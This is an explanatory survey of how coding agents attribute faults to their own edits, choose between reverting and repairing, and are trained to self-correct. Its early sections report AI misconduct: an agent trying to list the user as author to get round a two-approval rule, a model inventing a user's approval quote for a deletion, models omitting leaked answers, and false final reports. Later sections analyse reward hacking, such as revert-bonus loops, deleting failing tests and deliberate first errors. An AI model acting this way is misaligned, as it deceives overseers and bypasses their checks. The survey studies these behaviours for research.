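The September card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives a related measure, the share of training episodes that a classifier flagged for a final report that contradicted what the model had done. On a shared set of training environments, the share was 0.18% for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut cases, so these figures are probably underestimates. The classifier might miss a false claim that a test was already failing unless the record showed the test passing earlier.

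### Records that name the wrong party

An agent can also mislead whoever investigates a fault later by changing the record of who did what. In one of the 886 uses, Claude was trying to merge a code change that needed two approvals because an agent had written it. Following a note in its memory files, Claude tried to list the user as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval, but a permission check stopped it. If it had succeeded, the Git history would have credited the agent's edit to the user, and another session tracing a fault to that edit could have read the history correctly and still wrongly blamed the user.

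Similarly, Fable 5.1 once made up a quotation in which the user approved a deletion, because the operation required the user's explicit approval. Even one such quotation could make a destructive action look like the user's decision. Anthropic reports that its monitoring found this kind of workaround in fewer than 0.01% of the model's outputs.

### Accepting a fault that came from elsewhere

False acceptance is harder to find in published cases, but one incident from the June card shows how it could happen. A user launched a software release and asked Claude to monitor it. Claude searched for one type of error and reported that all was well, while 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. After the incident was discovered, Claude listed another alert as part of it. When the user doubted this, Claude noticed that the alert had fired about three and a half minutes before the release took effect.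 Claude had taken the connection from another agent's summary without comparing the times.

Here Claude blamed the user's release for a fault that existed before the release. An agent could make the same mistake about its own edit if it noticed a failure soon after editing and assumed the edit had caused it. Comparing the times of the edit and the failure would rule out the edit if the failure came first.

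Claude rightly apologised for its mistake in this case. But an apology after a challenge is weak evidence by itself that an agent knows it caused the fault, because an agent that gives way to every challenge would also apologise. Researchers could ask agents identically worded questions about faults they caused and faults they did not. An agent that recognises its own faults should accept blame much more often for the ones it caused.

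### When the user changed the code

Someone else's edits, rather than the agent's own, could realistically have caused a failure. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents When Users Touch the Code*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) found changes attributed to the user in 59.0% of SWE-chat sessions. While an agent is fixing a bug, their benchmark, SWE-Touch, inserts a small code edit that looks plausible but conflicts with the task. They checked that the developers' fix passes the tests without the edit and fails with it, so the agent cannot succeed by adding the right fix and leaving the edit alone.

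When the agent reaches the relevant code, the program applies the edit and sends a message presenting it as the user's. On 200 problems from SWE-bench Verified, the edits lowered the success rates of nine models by an average of 7.7 percentage points, with losses ranging from 1.3 points for GPT-5.5 to 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. In a control with seven of the models, edits that fitted the task changed the average success rate by only 0.1 points, so the harm came from the conflict with the task rather than the interruption.

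Tan and colleagues also tested four models with the edit but no message, which shows whether it helps an agent to know who made a change:

| Model | Success without the edit | With the edit, no message | With the edit and a message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 81.5% | 80.5% | 79.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 70.5% | 66.5% | 69.0% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 67.0% | 64.5% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 74.0% | 71.5% | 71.0% |

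The message helped only GLM 5.1, and the differences between the last two columns are small. Knowing that the user made a change doesn't tell the agent whether the change is wrong, and may make the agent reluctant to touch it. The conflicting behaviour was still there at the end of 63.3% of the runs that failed with the edit on problems the same model had solved without it. The figure was only 17.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, which more often replaced the edit with a wrong fix of its own.

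These results show only what agents did with the edit. An agent that kept the edit may have missed it, trusted the user, or considered it correct. Tan and colleagues therefore know what caused the conflict, but not what the agent would have said caused it.

In the version without a message, the program tries to insert the edit up to three times, so it may put the edit back after an agent has removed it. The agent could conclude that its own repair had failed to save, which would be a false acceptance, or it could compare the file with its trajectory and realise that someone else had changed it. Asking the agent at that point what had happened would provide the information missing from the second row of the table.

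### Why an agent might deny its own fault

An agent might falsely deny causing a fault for one of three reasons. It may not know that its edit caused the failure, because it has lost the record of the edit or has not connected the two. It may have the relevant evidence but judge its own edit too leniently. Or it may know that its edit is responsible and misreport the cause. In all three cases, the agent could write the same sentence in its report, such as "this test was already failing".

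Researchers could separate them by repeating a false denial from the same state and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | If the agent was ignorant | If it was lenient | If it misreported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show it the edit and a test result that links the edit to the failure | Denials fall sharply | Denials fall less | Denials remain |
| Present the same edit as a colleague's | Little change | It blames the edit more often | It blames the edit more often |
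| Ask only which commit to undo, with no report to the user | It picks the wrong commit | It often spares its own commit | It picks its own commit |

The second row cannot distinguish leniency from misreporting, because an agent that is hiding its own fault has no reason to protect a colleague. The third row can, because a misreporting agent knows which commit caused the fault. Real runs sometimes contain the same evidence. An agent's repair contradicts its report if it tells the user that the scheduler had an old bug but completes its own rename without mentioning it.

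There is some evidence for each explanation. Ignorance could explain the monitoring incident, in which Claude searched for the wrong error name and then repeated another agent's claim. Among the mistakes in the 886 uses, unverified guesses far outnumbered invented details. This suggests that agents often name the wrong cause because they have not checked, although both categories include many statements that are not about causes.

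The controlled experiments on authorship support the view that models are more lenient towards work attributed to them. Anthropic also found in September that Mythos 5.1 graded records of model behaviour slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them. No Claude model since Opus 4.7 had shown this. However, Mythos 5.1 was judging finished records, not explaining a failure in its own work.

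The best evidence on misreporting comes from an experiment in the June card that did not involve broken code. Anthropic gave models problems to solve on its internal systems, let the answers leak into places the models could read, and checked whether models that had seen the answers said so. All the Claude models became less likely to say so when the instructions called the use of leaked information cheating. Even when the instructions explicitly asked models to report leaks, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of cases. When someone asked them directly afterwards, the models admitted it in the vast majority of cases.

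The models therefore still had access to the information they had left out, and their reports were affected by how they expected others to view their behaviour. An agent might omit its own part in a failure for the same reason. But omitting something is less extreme than inventing an older bug. A direct question may also prompt an agent to reread a record it had overlooked.

Anthropic also examined Mythos 5's internal activity and found cases in which the model seemed aware that it was making up the content of a missing input. Examining internal activity could help detect false denials, because an agent's written reasoning may not mention everything that influences its report. Researchers would first have to identify which activity indicates that an agent knows its own edit caused a fault, using faults whose origin they had confirmed by rerunning the test.

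## Undoing the action or repairing around it

Once an agent suspects that its own earlier action caused a failure, it can revert the action, correct it in place, or compensate for it with a repair elsewhere. In the ten-step example, these options are to restore the old key name in both the settings file and the client, to finish the rename in the scheduler, or to add the 30-second fallback.

Correcting in place is usually best when the action was useful but incomplete, because reverting it would throw away the finished part. Reverting works well when nobody needed the action, and it restores code that has already run. Reverting becomes harder once later edits depend on the action. For example, restoring the whole settings file to its original version would also delete `connect_timeout`, which the client has needed since step 5.

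### How compensating repairs pile up

With the fallback in place, the scheduler's test passes and the agent moves on. Suppose two more problems appear over the following days, and the agent repairs each one where it shows up:

```python
settings = {"read_timeout": 120, "connect_timeout": 5}  # "timeout" renamed

limit = settings.get("timeout", 30)   # repair 1: the key was missing

def run(job):
    for n in (1, 2, 3):               # repair 2: jobs stopped after 30 seconds
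        try:
            return job.start(limit * n)
        except JobTimeout:
            pass

def report(rows):
    return list(dict.fromkeys(rows))  # repair 3: some rows appeared twice
```

Repair 2 retries a stopped job with a longer time limit. A job that needs 50 seconds stops after 30, when it has already written some of its rows, and the retry writes those rows again. Repair 3 removes the duplicates, but because the rows have no order numbers, it also removes a real order whenever a customer buys the same thing twice.

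When someone reports the missing order, the agent traces the fault to `report`, where `git blame` shows repair 3. If the agent removes repair 3, the duplicate rows return, which makes the repair look necessary. If it suspects the rename and restores the old key name, jobs get their 120 seconds again, but repair 3 still deletes real orders. The agent may then wrongly conclude that the rename wasn't the cause, although it wrote all three repairs because of the rename. To fix the program, the agent has to either restore the old key name or complete the rename, and remove all three repairs.

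### A rule for choosing

A simple calculation shows when reverting is worth the trouble. Let p be the chance that the suspected action is the cause, and s the chance that a forward repair, meaning a new change that leaves the action in place, will work. Reverting costs r and attempting the repair costs m. If the chosen response fails, the agent has to pay d for a further diagnosis. The expected costs are:

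- reverting: r + (1 − p)d
- repairing: m + (1 − s)d

Reverting takes less time on average than repairing when p > s + (r − m)/d, where p is the probability that reverting fixes the fault, s is the probability that repairing does, r and m are the times to revert and repair, and d is the time for further diagnosis if the first attempt fails. Suppose reverting takes 4 minutes, a repair takes 2, further diagnosis takes 20, and the repair has an even chance of working. The threshold for p is then 0.5 + (4 − 2)/20 = 0.6. At p = 0.8, reverting takes 8 minutes on average and repairing takes 12, including any further diagnosis.

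Leniency toward its own edits can change whether an agent reverts or repairs. In the earlier calculation with an unreliable test, an unbiased agent that saw one failure put the probability that its edit was to blame at 0.81, while a lenient agent put it at 0.53. With the losses assumed here, the unbiased agent would revert its edit and the lenient agent would repair around it.

The rule leaves out what happens after the visible failure disappears. A fallback that passes the test counts as a success even if it causes trouble next week. If the agent expects that trouble to take up 8 minutes on average and adds this to m, the threshold falls to 0.5 + (4 − 10)/20 = 0.2.

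The rule also assumes that reverting the action works whenever the action is the cause. But the failure will remain if another edit is enough to cause it, and reverting is the wrong fix if the agent's edit was correct and the test was wrong.

The agent can also test whether its action caused the fault before choosing. Suppose p is 0.6, where both options take an expected 12 minutes, and a one-minute test would settle the question. If the action is the cause, the agent reverts it in 4 minutes. If not, it attempts a repair, which takes an expected 12 minutes. The expected total is 1 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 12 = 8.2 minutes, so testing first is faster than choosing either option immediately.

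### How often agents go back

People who develop machine-learning models often return to an approach they had set aside. In *TraceML*, Yan, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for the same behaviour in two agents and compared the agents' runs with people's public work in seven competitions on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. They counted a version of the code as a return if it resembled an earlier version more than it resembled the one just before it, with something different in between. They counted a fall below the run's best score as a setback.

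| | Top humans | Codex | MLEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns to an earlier approach | 531 of 5,838 eligible versions (9.1%) | 1 of 658 | 0 of 344 |
| Setbacks after which the score recovered | 79% | 89% | 41% |
| Recoveries that set a new best score | 96% | 56% | 100% |

If they had returned to earlier versions at the same rate as the top humans, Codex would have done so about 60 times and MLEvolve about 31. For the top humans, 78% of returns led to a better score than that of the version they went back to. Codex recovered from drops in score by continuing to change its current code, but its recoveries led to a new best score less often than people's did.

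These figures come from only ten Codex runs and three MLEvolve searches, and one of the Codex runs accounts for 60% of the changes between versions. Both agents used GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, and had twelve hours, while people had weeks. The zero for MLEvolve may also be an artefact of how Yan and colleagues divide up its search. MLEvolve grows a tree of candidate programs, and they treat each path through the tree as a separate trajectory. If MLEvolve resumes work from an earlier program, it starts a new path, so the return would not be counted.

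Yan and colleagues think that Codex needs a searchable history of its own work. That is plausible, but they did not test whether such a history would make Codex return to earlier work. A lower score can also have causes other than a fault, so the study measures whether agents do this, not whether they recognise their own mistakes.

Some agents do undo their edits often. Gupta and colleagues reconstructed the code after each edit in runs on SWE-bench Verified and compared it with patches known to pass the tests. They measured what share of the nearest such patch was still missing. An edit that increases this share is a step backwards. In successful runs, the proportion of backward steps among the edits that changed the share had little to do with how many problems a model solved:

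| Model | Backward steps | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.3% | 80.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.0% | 96.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.2% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 16.9% | 78.3% |

A separate count of undo commands gave a similar ranking. Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14.0 per 100 edits, Claude Opus 4.6 used 8.7, and the GPT models used almost none. On SWE-bench Pro, where repairs usually involve more files, backward steps stayed below 6% for every model.

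Neither measure shows whether an agent was right to undo something. Removing part of a correct patch counts as a backward step, but removing a wrong edit usually does not, because the share of the correct patch still missing stays the same. The count of undo commands includes both kinds of removal. Gupta and colleagues also excluded temporary reverts with `git stash`, so the figures leave out the usual way to compare edited code with the original.

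### Repairs that go round in circles

An agent can also keep trying to repair a fault without fixing it or undoing what caused it. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan et al., 2026) found loops in 5.2% of about 43,000 trajectories from coding agents at Meta. It counts repeated failed attempts to fix errors the agent introduced as loops, but also other repetition, such as repeatedly reading the same file. It does not report how many loops began with a fault the agent had caused.

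In Wink, a second model checks the agent's trajectory every few steps and, if it finds a problem, advises the agent to try something else. After a single piece of advice, agents recovered from 94% of loops and from 91% of all the problems Wink detected, which also included ignored instructions and failed tool calls. In conversations that needed several pieces of advice, the rates were 74% and 79%. Agents counted as recovered if the behaviour stopped and they made progress over the next 15 steps, so an agent would count whether it reverted its faulty edit or added a workaround.

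These rates have no comparison group, and Nanda and colleagues saw some agents recover before the advice arrived. In a separate comparison, Wink detected a problem in 15.1% of its checks when it gave advice and 18.6% when it only watched. In a 15-day trial, engineers had to step in 4.2% less often with Wink switched on. The advice therefore helps, but much less than a 91% recovery rate suggests.

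Further attempts can also break a program that already works. In one experiment from *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave two small models correct programs and asked them to revise the code, but allowed them to leave it unchanged. Some prompts included an execution trace (here, a report of how many tests passed and how others failed) from either the current program or an earlier, faulty version.

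The larger model, which has 14 billion parameters, broke 4 of 135 programs when given a current trace and 34 when given an out-of-date one. In one program, the earlier repair had changed the letter shift in a cipher from 12 to 4. The smaller model, given the out-of-date trace, changed it back to 12 in all five trials.

Neutral text of the same length as the old trace led the larger model to break 17 programs, so the trace was not the only source of damage. The model broke 34 programs with the old trace, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Part of the problem seems to be that a long prompt about a working program leads the model to change something.

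 It edited the code in 78% of the trials with neutral text, compared with 47% of those with a current trace.

Gao and colleagues also give a formula for when another revision does harm. Let q be the chance that the current program is correct, α the chance that a revision repairs a faulty program, and β the chance that it breaks a correct one. One more revision changes the chance of having a correct program by:

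(1 − q)α − qβ

This is negative when q > α/(α + β). With current traces, the larger model repaired 120 of 135 faulty programs and broke 4 of 135 correct ones, so the threshold is 120/124, or about 0.97. Gao and colleagues did not test out-of-date traces on faulty programs. If such traces led to as many repairs, the threshold would be 120/154, or about 0.78. An agent that is 90% sure its code is correct should then revise again if its trace is current, but stop if the trace is out of date.

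Reverting a change can leave an agent with outdated information, because restoring a file does not change what the agent has already read. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) tested this by altering a file, letting an agent read it and then restoring it. The agent often repeated an answer based on the altered version. An agent using GLM 5.2 recovered in 15 of 40 tasks without any notice, in 23 with a warning and in 31 when it saw exactly what had changed. A system that corrected the outdated text in the conversation, or required the agent to read the file again, reached 40 of 40.

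Sometimes the agent should discard the whole attempt. *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (2026) compared repairs guided by traces with writing new programs on the same budget. When the failing test was hidden, repair was no more productive than writing new programs. If the model has misunderstood the problem, a trace only describes a program based on that misunderstanding.

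### Checkpoints and snapshots

Gao and colleagues tested a harness with checkpoints, which kept the last version of a program to pass a set of tests and rejected any revision that failed them. When the programs were correct at the start, an ordinary loop left 13 of 135 broken, and the loop with checkpoints left none. When the programs were faulty at the start, the ordinary loop repaired 100 of 135, and the loop with checkpoints repaired 93. All 13 broken programs came from three of the 27 tasks, so the benefit is uncertain.

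A checkpoint also preserves any fault that its tests miss. In the ten-step example, the client's tests passed at step 6, after the rename. A checkpoint saved then would have contained the fault, so returning to it from step 8 would not have helped.

A full machine snapshot also saves what Git leaves out, such as databases and running services. Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, tested whether agents benefit from resuming at such snapshots. Graviet works for Daytona, whose snapshots they used. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 five command-line tasks, with five trials each, and compared starting fresh with continuing from a promising snapshot on the same token budget. The agent solved 17 of 25 trials when it started fresh and 6 when it continued from a snapshot.

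One reason is that a snapshot preserves mistakes along with progress. When the saved code contained a plausible but wrong solution, the new agent often edited around it without questioning it. The new agent also had no memory of the earlier work. In one case, an agent continuing from a snapshot used about 190,000 tokens, while a successful fresh attempt needed about 90,000. Continuing from a snapshot also left less of the budget for each attempt.

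Graviet and Shah built a task that kept progress in a database outside Git. Agents that resumed from a snapshot solved it in 4 of 5 trials, while those that started afresh or received only the saved code changes never solved it. The task shows that Git can miss progress that an agent needs, but not how often this matters in ordinary work.

### Undo and retry in cloud operations

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, built undoing into a system of agents that repair failures in cloud services. Before a repair, the system records the state of the service. An agent then runs up to 20 commands, and the system compares the severity of the problem before and after. Severity is a weighted sum:

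μ = w₁ × (alerts) + w₂ × (broken service guarantees) + w₃ × (unhealthy machines)

If severity (μ) is no higher than before the repair, the changes stay. Otherwise, an undo agent reverses the recorded actions, starting with the most recent. In one example, an agent installs a faulty version of a program and severity rises from 15 to 30, so the system undoes the repair, severity returns to 15, and the agent can try something else. The system judges only the result of a repair, so severity may rise temporarily, for instance from 12 to 18 before it falls to 9.

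This rule makes self-attribution partly unnecessary, because the system undoes a harmful repair whether or not the agent suspects itself. But the rule catches only harm that appears before the comparison. If a repair renamed a key and this broke the scheduler only at the next restart, the system would keep the change.

STRATUS solved at least 1.5 times as many repair problems as earlier agents on two benchmarks, using models such as GPT-4o. Chen and colleagues credit much of its success on complex problems to undo-and-retry. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a review that covers STRATUS, notes that the evidence for such practices comes mainly from code repositories and test environments. STRATUS also allows only one agent to change the service at a time. In a shared project, where several agents may make changes at once, undoing one agent's action could damage another's work.

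### When undoing is impossible or harmful

An agent cannot unsend an email, and it can restore a deleted table only from a backup. For such actions, r in the decision rule is so large that the threshold exceeds 1. With the other numbers from the example, this happens whenever reverting takes more than 12 minutes. STRATUS avoids such actions by refusing commands it cannot undo or replacing them with safer ones, such as moving a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that STRATUS's rules may miss some destructive commands and that perfect undo is difficult when an action affects outside systems.

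A compensating repair is the right response to an irreversible action. If an agent emailed a customer the wrong price, it can only send a correction. It should also record both messages, so that nobody later treats the first price as valid.

Reverting can destroy good work too, as with the five correct patches that agents wrote and then lost. Gupta and colleagues describe a run in which Gemini 3 Flash wrote a correct repair for Django with its first edit. Its second edit replaced the repair with a more complicated condition. The model refined that condition in three more edits but never returned to the first version, and the run failed.

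Gemini 3.1 Pro got a better result from reverting a correct repair. It had fixed a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, but one of its own later checks still gave a suspicious result. It restored the original file, found a second, older bug, and repaired both. The first repair already passed the benchmark's tests, but the extra work removed another bug from the library. Gemini could have run the same experiment without removing the repair by testing the original version in a separate directory.

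## Training agents to back out of their own mistakes

Models are worse at correcting their own errors than other people's. Developers can also try to overcome this blind spot by training models to find and undo their own mistakes, usually with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a program gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what earned a high reward.

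### What a reward for the final result teaches

The simplest reward is 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 if it does not. GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, has the model attempt the same task several times and compares the results:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − the average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training assigns every action in an attempt the advantage of the whole attempt, then makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

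Suppose a model attempts the ten-step example eight times and makes the careless rename each time. Two attempts end with a complete rename, two with the 30-second fallback and four with a broken scheduler. No test covers the time limit, so the first four attempts each get a reward of 1 and the other four get 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, which gives each successful attempt an advantage of (1 − 0.5)/0.5 = +1. Training therefore encourages the fallback as strongly as the complete rename. It also encourages the careless rename in the four successful attempts and discourages it equally in the four failed ones. These effects cancel, so the model learns nothing about step 3.

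A hidden test of the 120-second limit would distinguish the two repairs. Only the two complete renames would then earn a reward of 1, with an advantage of about +1.7, and the fallback would get an advantage of about −0.6. The careless rename would still not be penalized separately.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured what this kind of training changes. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with GRPO and compared the trained model's next actions with the untrained model's in identical situations. The tasks were multi-turn coding and FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole.

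| | Coding | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situations where the trained model acted better | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Situations just after an inserted error where it acted better | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Success after an inserted error, untrained model | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Success after an inserted error, trained model | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The model learned to recover from errors but not to avoid them. During training on the coding task, the reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single steps fell by 0.097. The trained model's advantage over the untrained one also shrank or disappeared when the agent had few turns, as expected if that advantage depends on having time to recover.

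These results do not show that the trained model identified what had gone wrong. The inserted error was always the immediately preceding step, so the model did not have to locate it. The model could also choose a good next move without identifying what had caused the situation.

### Giving credit to single steps

To discourage the careless rename itself, training has to assign credit to individual steps. Let V(s) be the average final reward that the agent earns from state s, and Q(s, a) the average if it takes action a there. The advantage of the action is:

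A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Suppose the agent succeeds in 80% of runs from the state before step 3, but in only 60% after the careless rename. The rename's advantage is 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2, even in a run that ends well. At step 9 the average success rate is 50%, and either repair raises it to 95%, so both repairs have an advantage of +0.45. With the hidden test, the fallback would lower the success rate to perhaps 5%, for an advantage of −0.45. Credit for single steps therefore penalizes the step that did the damage, but it separates a good repair from a bad one only if the final reward does.

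These averages are hard to measure for agents. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that one can't rerun a step many times if it sends an email or deletes a file, and that paying people to label every step costs too much. They derive an estimate from the model itself:

A(s, a) = β log(π(a | s) / π₀(a | s))

π is the probability of the action after reinforcement learning, π₀ is its probability before, and β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the two close. If training halved the probability of a rename and β is 0.1, the estimate is 0.1 × log 0.5 ≈ −0.07. The formula is exact only if training has found the best possible policy. Oh and colleagues used it to score finished runs, not to train agents. On Who&When, the formula located the faulty step almost as accurately as a method trained for that purpose. But the estimate reflects whatever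 the original training rewarded. If the fallback and the complete rename earned the same reward, the estimate gives no reason to prefer either.

Another way to score a step is the but-for test. *Progressive Agent Skill Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for agents that edit their own written instructions, with a "rollback reward" that compares the old and edited instructions on the same query. For code, one could run the scheduler's test with and without the rename and penalise the rename immediately. Like any but-for test, this would miss the rename if the agent had also changed the loader, because the test would fail either way.

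Accurate step rewards help. In FrozenLake, where Zhu and colleagues could calculate the value of every move, adding those values to the training removed much of the model's weakness when it had few turns. On a function-calling benchmark with no exact values, two methods that estimate them did about as well as GRPO. Zhu and colleagues had more success with the simpler change of varying the number of turns allowed during training, which improved results with both few and many turns and reduced the decline in the quality of single steps.

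### Why a bonus for reverting fails

A developer who wants agents to revert their mistakes might give a reward of 1 for solving a task and a bonus of 0.2 for each revert. An agent that solves the task without mistakes earns 1. An agent that breaks the code and restores it five times before solving the task earns 1 + 5 × 0.2 = 2. An agent that never solves the task but repeats the cycle ten times also earns 2. Agents trained with reinforcement learning tend to learn to exploit such loopholes, because the training strengthens whatever behavior earns more reward.

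If the reward is the change in the share of passing tests, an agent gains nothing overall by breaking code and then restoring it. An edit that lowers the share from 0.9 to 0.6 earns −0.3, and restoring the code earns +0.3, which cancels the loss.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell gave the general form in 1999, under the name potential-based shaping. One chooses a function Φ, the potential, that measures how promising a state is. For each step from state s to state s′, the agent receives an extra reward:

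F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the reward is the plain difference used above. With γ = 0.99, breaking the code earns 0.99 × 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.306 and restoring it earns 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.291. Because the restoration comes one step later, its reward is discounted to 0.99 × 0.291 ≈ 0.288, and the total is about −0.018. An agent that left the code alone for two steps would receive exactly the same total, so the agent still gains nothing by breaking the code and restoring it.

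The reason is that the potentials of all the states in between cancel. Over a run of T steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Setting the potential Φ to zero at the end of every run makes the shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every run that starts from s₀. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that such rewards never change which behaviour is best, though they can help the agent find it sooner.

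That guarantee is also the method's main limit here. If the fallback and the complete rename both raise the share of passing tests from 0.6 back to 0.9, both earn +0.3. They also get the same final reward, so this kind of shaping cannot favor one over the other. A developer who wants agents to prefer the complete rename has to change the final reward, for example by adding tests of the scheduler's time limit or by deducting 0.2 if a faulty edit is still in place at the end. The deduction applies only at the end, so an agent gains nothing by repeatedly making and undoing faulty edits. To use it, though, someone first has to establish which edits are faulty.

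The agent also has to be unable to change how the potential is measured. If 6 of 10 tests pass and the agent deletes the 4 that fail, the share of tests passing rises from 0.6 to 1, and the agent receives a reward of +0.4 for making the code harder to check.

### SCoRe

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) presents SCoRe, an early attempt to train models to correct their own answers. The model answers a question, reads a message that its answer might contain an error, and answers again. The message is the same whether or not the first answer was right.

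Kumar and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers was not enough. The model can earn the full reward by improving its answer on the second attempt, but also by learning to answer well at once and then changing nothing. In their experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning led to the latter. SCoRe therefore begins by training only the second answer, while a penalty keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains both answers and adds a bonus to the second:

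bonus = α × (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Kumar and colleagues recommend a value of α above 1. On competition mathematics with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and on short programming problems with Gemini 1.0 Pro, the results were:

| | First answer correct | Second answer correct | Wrong answers corrected | Correct answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, original model | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
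| Mathematics, SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Programming, original model | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| Programming, SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The last two columns are shares of all problems. In mathematics, most of the improvement came from leaving correct answers alone. Out of 500 problems, SCoRe corrected 29 wrong answers, 6 more than the original model, and made 7 correct answers wrong, compared with 79 for the original model. In programming, most of the improvement came from correcting more wrong answers.

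The bonus resembles potential-based shaping but leaves out the term for the first step. With α = 2, a wrong answer followed by a correct one earns 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 in total, while two correct answers earn 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A model that received credit for the total would therefore do best to get its first answer wrong on purpose. Adding the missing term, α × r₁, to the first reward would fix this, since two correct answers would then earn 4 and a wrong answer followed by a correct one would still earn 3. There is no sign that the model made deliberate mistakes in mathematics, where 60.0% of first answers were correct both with and without the bonus.

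SCoRe taught the model more than a habit of retrying. Kumar and colleagues compared a majority vote over 32 independent answers per problem with one over 16 answers and a correction of each. The independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, and the answers with corrections raised it by 10.5. The model also learned when to leave an answer unchanged. But the task always made clear which work might be wrong and that the model had produced it, so the model never had to trace a fault to its origin.

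### Training on inserted errors

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for ways to teach correction with less. One is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate written examples. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, took correct solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles and put wrong steps into a fifth of them. After each wrong step they added "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. The three small models were trained to produce the admission and the correction, but not the wrong step.

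The training hardly helped. Accuracy in multiplication rose by less than 5 points, and in Sudoku by roughly 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. Wu and colleagues then tested how often the models recognised an error, using either inserted errors or errors from a version of the same model that they had trained on correct solutions only:

| Model and task | Inserted errors recognised | Model-made errors recognised |
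|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, Qwen2.5 corrected only 40% of the model-made errors, compared with 99% of the inserted ones. When it failed to correct a model-made error, it repeated the original mistake a quarter of the time.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the difference lies in the context of the errors. A model makes its errors at particular points in particular problems, while their program inserted errors at random points. For multiplication, they also checked whether the inserted errors looked unlike real ones, and found that the program could reproduce, digit for digit, at least 95% of the errors that each model made.

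This conclusion is convincing because the models saw only text. A wrong step in a given solution is the same input whoever wrote it, so authorship cannot explain the fall from 94% to 8%. More likely, a model makes mistakes in calculations it finds hard, and then finds them just as hard to check. A randomly placed error usually falls on a step the model could do easily. However, the check on multiplication does not confirm this for Sudoku, where the largest fall occurred.

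Kumar and colleagues had seen a similar gap in a model they trained on pairs of wrong and correct programs collected in advance. It repaired another model's programs almost as well as SCoRe did (59.8% against 60.6%). But its accuracy fell by 1.8 points when it was asked to correct its own programs, while SCoRe's rose by 12.2 points.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues trained models to give a signal when they should go back. In *Step Back to Leap Forward* (2025), the task was to combine four numbers by arithmetic to reach a target. Half of the 500,000 training examples were correct solutions. The other half began correctly, made an artificial error and ended with a special symbol for backtracking. The results on targets that had appeared in training were:

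| Training and use | Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions only, one answer | 28.6% | 34.0% |
| With backtracking examples, one answer | 28.9% | 27.6% |
| With backtracking examples, 32 candidates, no going back | 70.7% | 60.2% |
| The same, going back once | 73.5% | 64.1% |

The examples alone did not make the models better at solving the problems, and made the larger one worse. Nearly all of the gain came from generating 32 candidates, dropping those that contained the symbol and choosing the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. Going back added only about 3 or 4 points, so the symbol was useful mainly for filtering out bad candidates. The error in this task was always in the latest step, so the models never had to look further back for a cause.

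### Training on errors that agents really made

If inserted errors are unsuitable for training, developers can train an agent on its actual failures instead. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Agent-R*. Their program explores a tree of attempts at the same task. According to the survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), the model labels each action in its own failed attempts as good, bad or uncertain and identifies the first bad one. The program cuts the failed attempt there and continues it with a successful attempt that branched off at the same point. Training on these combined records improved results in three simulated environments by 5.59% over earlier methods.

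Of the methods here, Agent-R comes closest to practising self-attribution, because the model has to find its own first mistake, but it does so when it already knows that the attempt failed. The combined records may also teach something false. In the scheduler example, the record would show the agent renaming the key, noticing its mistake and then continuing as if the key had never been renamed. In a real project, the key would keep its new name until the agent changed it back. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to methods that revise only the agent's text.

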